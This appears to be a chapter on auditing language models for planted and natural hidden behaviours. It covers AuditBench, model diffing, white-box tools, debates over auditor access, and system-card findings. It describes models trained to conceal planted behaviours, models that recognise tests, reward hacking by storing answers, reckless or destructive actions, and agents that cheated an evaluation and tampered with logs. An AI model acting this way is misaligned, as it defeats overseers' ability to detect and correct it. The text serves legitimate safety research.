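One model is too few to establish which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others, such as giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, need a particular context.

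Each behaviour was planted in some models by training them on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and in others by training them on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown it. Before further training, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained models on about 9%.

The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method, SFT, trained models on answers from which another model had removed the confession. The stronger method, KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write, and reduced the confession rate to about 1–2%. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confessions gave 56 models.

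The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An attempt succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten was a match. This standard is generous, since an attempt could succeed with nine wrong guesses.

In every configuration, the agent could chat with the model and set its instructions. Twelve of the 13 configurations added a tool. Three black-box tools change the format of the conversation:

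- Prefilling lets the agent write the beginning of the model's answer.
- User sampling makes the model write the user's next message.
- Text completion makes the model continue a text outside any conversation.

Each also has a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model writes many prompts, runs them and gives the agent the results. Petri, another black-box tool, holds long conversations with the model in preset scenarios and summarises the most worrying of those conversations.

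The five white-box tools are steering towards honesty, steering towards confession, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

| Tool | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
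| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The effect of the white-box tools depended on how the model had been trained:

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Average success with white-box tools, compared with chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
| Conversations | SFT | About the same (roughly 34%) |
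| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

Each group contains 14 models, so the average effect over all 56 is close to zero. Steering towards honesty accounts for much of this poor result. The other four white-box tools average about three points above chat alone.

The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle tools read activations from 50 generic prompts, while the scaffolded tools used prompts written for the investigation, so these results do not show that prompts contain more information than activations. The same black-box tools did not help at all without scaffolding, which means much of the scaffolded tools' advantage must come from the helper model. A fairer comparison would also run the activation-reading tools on the helper's prompts.

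The best tool, scaffolded text completion, may also have worked by recovering training data. It found the behaviour in 86.6% of attempts on document-trained models with SFT, and in 82.6% with KTO. These models learned from documents that describe their behaviour, so asking them to continue a document is a good way to get such a description. The tool would help less with a fault that no document describes. On conversation-trained models with KTO, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 made the agent less successful.

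Different behaviours also required different tools. Chat alone rarely revealed the special treatment of Anthropic staff, and no white-box tool helped. With scaffolded user sampling, a model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tried such messages itself and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with SFT. For a model that criticises AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles, but two of the scaffolded black-box tools reached 15.

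### Why good evidence can fail to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by checking whether the outputs contained useful evidence. They found that tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's success rate, and they call this the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the attempts in which it was available. When the agent could use prefilling, it often started the model's response with words that the model would probably have written anyway.

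Tools could also distract the agent. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it otherwise did, and many of its questions were about problems the summaries had suggested. As a result, it found that the model deferred to users who were wrong in 41 of 64 attempts instead of 17, but found its strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 instead of 60. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have.

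An auditing agent can still miss the right explanation when it has relevant evidence. One model writes code that passes impossible tests by storing the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of programming-competition problems, which was a good clue. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and didn't think to test for stored answers. The same problem occurs with black-box tools. Petri's summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

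The size of the gap therefore depends on the auditor as well as the tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards. A better agent might learn more from the same activations, but it might also learn more from ordinary conversation, so it is not obvious that better agents would favour white-box tools.

### Comparing a model with its base

An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can look for what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested this on 33 models that researchers had deliberately trained to have unusual properties. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and calculated

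δ = average of (h_tuned − h_original),

where h is the activation vector in a middle layer. They did this separately for each of the first five token positions.

The difference δ often indicates what the model was trained on, even though the texts are unrelated to that training. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training data consisting only of number sequences. Translating its δ into words produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", among other words. Adding δ to the activations as a steering vector introduced a "cozy cat coffee" into a joke about a barista.

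An AI agent that had these results and could send five prompts to both versions of each model identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. With the results but no prompts, it still identified the subject for 82%. With 50 prompts but without the results, it did so for only 39%. It identified specific details for 30% of the models with the results and five prompts, and for 1% with 50 prompts alone.

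This is the best result for internal evidence in these audits, but the models may be unusually easy to audit. If every training example is about baking, representing baking all the time helps the network fit them. To test this explanation, Minder and colleagues ran both versions of a model and replaced only the part of the tuned activations that lies along δ with the same part of the original activations. For example, if δ points along the first unit, a tuned state of (5, 2) and an original state of (3, 1) give an edited state of (3, 2).

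The edit made the tuned models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. In two of the three models tested, it made them better at predicting ordinary text, which is what one would expect if δ were a form of overfitting. (The researchers did not rely on random vectors for comparison because, as with steering vectors, many directions have little effect on the output. They used differences between pairs of ordinary activations.)

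Adding 4,000 unrelated texts for every 40,000 fine-tuning documents made the traces much less visible. With equal numbers of both, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for recognising the general subject. However, some models then learned the intended false facts less well, which is a drawback for anyone trying to plant a behaviour. Ordinary chat training, which uses many kinds of data, left little or no readable trace, so a commercial model's faults will probably be harder to read from its activations.

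*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) applies two such comparisons to the AuditBench models. The white-box method subtracts the original weights from the tuned ones and keeps only the strongest direction of change in each weight matrix. This greatly improved detection on the document-trained models but hardly helped on the conversation-trained ones.

The other method compares only the two models' output probabilities. Suppose the original model gives a word a probability of 0.1% and the tuned model gives it 1%. The word would still rarely appear in a sample, but its probability has risen tenfold, and amplifying that difference makes the word appear often enough to notice. This method performed as well as the white-box one. It can also work without the original model, by comparing the tuned model with a version of itself that has safety instructions in its prompt.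 Auditors can therefore find a planted behaviour from a model's outputs even when the model never mentions it in ordinary conversation.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested white-box tools on faults that had arisen naturally. In one example, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function that takes two numbers, misleadingly named "max" and "min", and returns a random number that can be larger than "max". Gemma described the range wrongly in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers changed the names to "a" and "b", so the names were a cause of the error.

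An AI investigator found thousands of unexpected behaviours in this way, mostly in real conversations between users and chatbots, and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. The researchers turned its experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. They counted a claim as true if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed by at most 15. Other AI agents then read the original conversations and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some of these agents could also use a tool that reads activations: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary sentences.

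The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the chance that the agent gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Agent | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
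| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any of the agents, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a smaller target model and when the agent could use the tools more often. The researchers also had another AI model spend a night trying to improve the tools' prompts and settings, but it didn't succeed.

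The tools did influence the agents' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude became more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on the false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on the true ones, an overall loss of about two points.

Karvonen and colleagues think the main problem is that the tools describe what the activations represent without identifying causes. For each of 479 true claims, they checked the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions, and they found the cause explicitly stated for only three. In one misleading case, a user asked about streamers' goals, and Gemma requested data about a streamer called "xqc", a name it had copied from an example elsewhere in its instructions. The activations contained information about famous streamers, so the agent with the tool concluded that Gemma had produced the name from its own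 knowledge. The agent without the tool noticed the copying by reading the prompt.

This also helps explain why the same kinds of tools do better in auditing games. Narrow fine-tuning often makes a model represent something that has no source in the prompt, such as reward models while it writes a recipe, and this stands out. In a natural case like the misleading parameter names, the cause is already in the prompt, so seeing it in the activations adds little.

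Two features of the test put white-box methods at a disadvantage. It uses only behaviours whose causes an auditor can find by changing the prompt, which is where looking inside the model is least necessary. The agents also can't change activations, since this would come close to running the experiment they are supposed to predict. But researchers established the causal role of the plans in the Sokoban network and the chocolate features in Claude by changing activations. The results are therefore strong evidence against three ways of reading activations, but only weak evidence against white-box methods in general.

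Asking the model about itself did not get around these limits. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved considerably, but in each case the other model, trained on the same data, predicted the behaviour just as well, so there was no sign that the models were using private knowledge of their own workings.

### How much access an auditor needs

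These experiments bear on an older dispute about what developers should have to show outside auditors. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) considers two kinds of access besides black-box and white-box. Grey-box access covers inputs, outputs and some internal information, such as output probabilities. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

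By this classification, the method that amplifies differences in output probabilities needs grey-box access, although its inventors call it black-box.

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can't test every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter and can miss rare failures. Network C, described earlier, is an extreme example because it adds correctly unless one input is 48,613. A developer who knows the tests can also make the model pass them without fixing the underlying fault. White-box access lets auditors search for harmful inputs more efficiently, study parts of the system separately, and use fine-tuning to look for dormant abilities.

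Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, mainly because the evidence it provides is definitely about the system. If a hiring system rejects an applicant and then accepts the same application under another name, an auditor can see the problem without a theory of the system's activations. Black-box tests also keep the developer's technology secret, cost less, and still work after the developer changes the architecture. Cen and Alur accept that these tests aren't always sufficient, since the results cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. They suggest treating an audit as a statistical test, with the legal presumption as the starting hypothesis, and using the evidence that test requires to decide how much further access to grant.

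The two positions are more compatible than their titles suggest. A few bad outputs can prove that a fault exists, but ruling one out is much harder. Suppose an auditor tests 3,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use and does not find a particular fault. This is good evidence that the fault affects fewer than one such prompt in 1,000, because at that rate the chance of missing it in every test would be only about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But the result does not rule out a fault that appears only on prompts that are rare in ordinary use, or one in a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

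White-box access does not yet close this gap. Even identifying the smallest set of attention heads behind one simple answer can take hundreds of thousands of interventions, and it wouldn't rule out a hidden behaviour elsewhere. The auditing games are a better argument for access to the training data than for white-box access. In 2025, the successful teams had the training data and the unsuccessful team did not, and the most successful tool in AuditBench probably recovered something similar to training data. White-box access is still worth having, because an auditor with it can also use every black-box method.

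### Whether looking inside has repaid the effort

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the returns from mechanistic research have been close to nil. It compares modern models to the weather, a complex system that meteorologists forecast without following individual molecules. It also argues that an explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks are. It then lists methods that disappointed after early excitement. One study of a 70-billion-parameter model took months to find the parts involved in a single task, and those parts worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

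The essay proposes studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead, and using them to detect and change traits such as honesty. This still requires white-box access, so the essay objects to explaining models neuron by neuron and circuit by circuit, not to looking inside them.

The best reply is that an audit needs to answer particular questions, not explain a model completely, and internal methods have sometimes answered questions that other methods could not. The chocolate omelette is the clearest example from an audit, because searching the training data failed and switching the features on and off confirmed their role. The Sokoban study used its explanation of the network to choose a change in the weights that let the network solve a much larger puzzle. "Close to nil" therefore seems too harsh a judgement of the science.

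Anthropic concluded in 2025 that its auditing game did not establish whether interpretability helps in real audits. Later results for white-box tools were mixed in AuditBench and negative for natural behaviour. Some researchers reply that the tools are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which an internal tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. The tool's suggested cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. A list of plausible guesses does not establish which one is right, and Karvonen and colleagues consider this the more important problem.

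### What developers report about deployed models

Developers publish some results from assessments of their own models in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model behaved about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 in behavioural tests, but sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. The company's analyses of the model's internals indicated that it was aware, while taking these actions, that they were transgressive.

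The two kinds of evidence are consistent. The behavioural tests established what the model did, and the internal analysis suggested that this was not simply the result of a misunderstanding. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because clearer instructions may help if the model has misunderstood the situation but not if it already represents its action as breaking a rule. The internal finding is less certain, since a feature related to wrongdoing could be active just because the conversation is about something dangerous. In the 2025 game, for example, a feature about AI misbehaviour responded to a prompt on that topic.

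Written and internal evidence can differ on evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognises a test. According to the same card, Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about how it would be graded, but did not always mention them in its text, so a search of the text alone would have missed some cases. Karvonen and colleagues point out that Anthropic uses internal tools for such questions because no independent answer is available, and that the system cards are mostly cautious about how far to trust the results.

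Good behaviour in a test can also be less informative if the model recognises the test, because it may behave differently elsewhere. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, but also that it said significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. Some of the improvement could come from the model behaving better when it recognises a test, and the behavioural scores alone cannot show how much.

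### Inferring motives from actions and written reasoning

Investigators may also have to explain a past incident. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, a safety research group. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of their findings, that the agents found a universal way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours. They then worked together for several days to get the scoring program to accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs.

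The order of events suggests that the agents were trying to obtain a passing score. If they had only wanted to complete the tasks, they would have had little reason to spend days on the scoring program after finding a way to complete them. The tampering is harder to interpret on its own, since an agent might alter a log to hide what it has done or to make the scoring program accept a false result. The agents' written reasoning can help here, because an agent may write down the purpose of a step before taking it.

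Written reasoning is an output, so it belongs to the behavioural description even when it appears to describe the model's internal process. Karvonen and colleagues found natural cases in which a model's written reasoning did not reflect what caused its answer. Investigators can partly guard against this by checking whether the reasoning predicts what the agent does next.

In an earlier assessment of GPT-5, described in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used an AI to review the model's written reasoning. The review detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. That conclusion is harder to support than the finding of cheating. A written plan to cheat, followed by cheating, is strong evidence of intent, but the absence of a written plan to underperform is reassuring only if the model would have written one down.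 METR therefore also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about the model, and the answers made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading.
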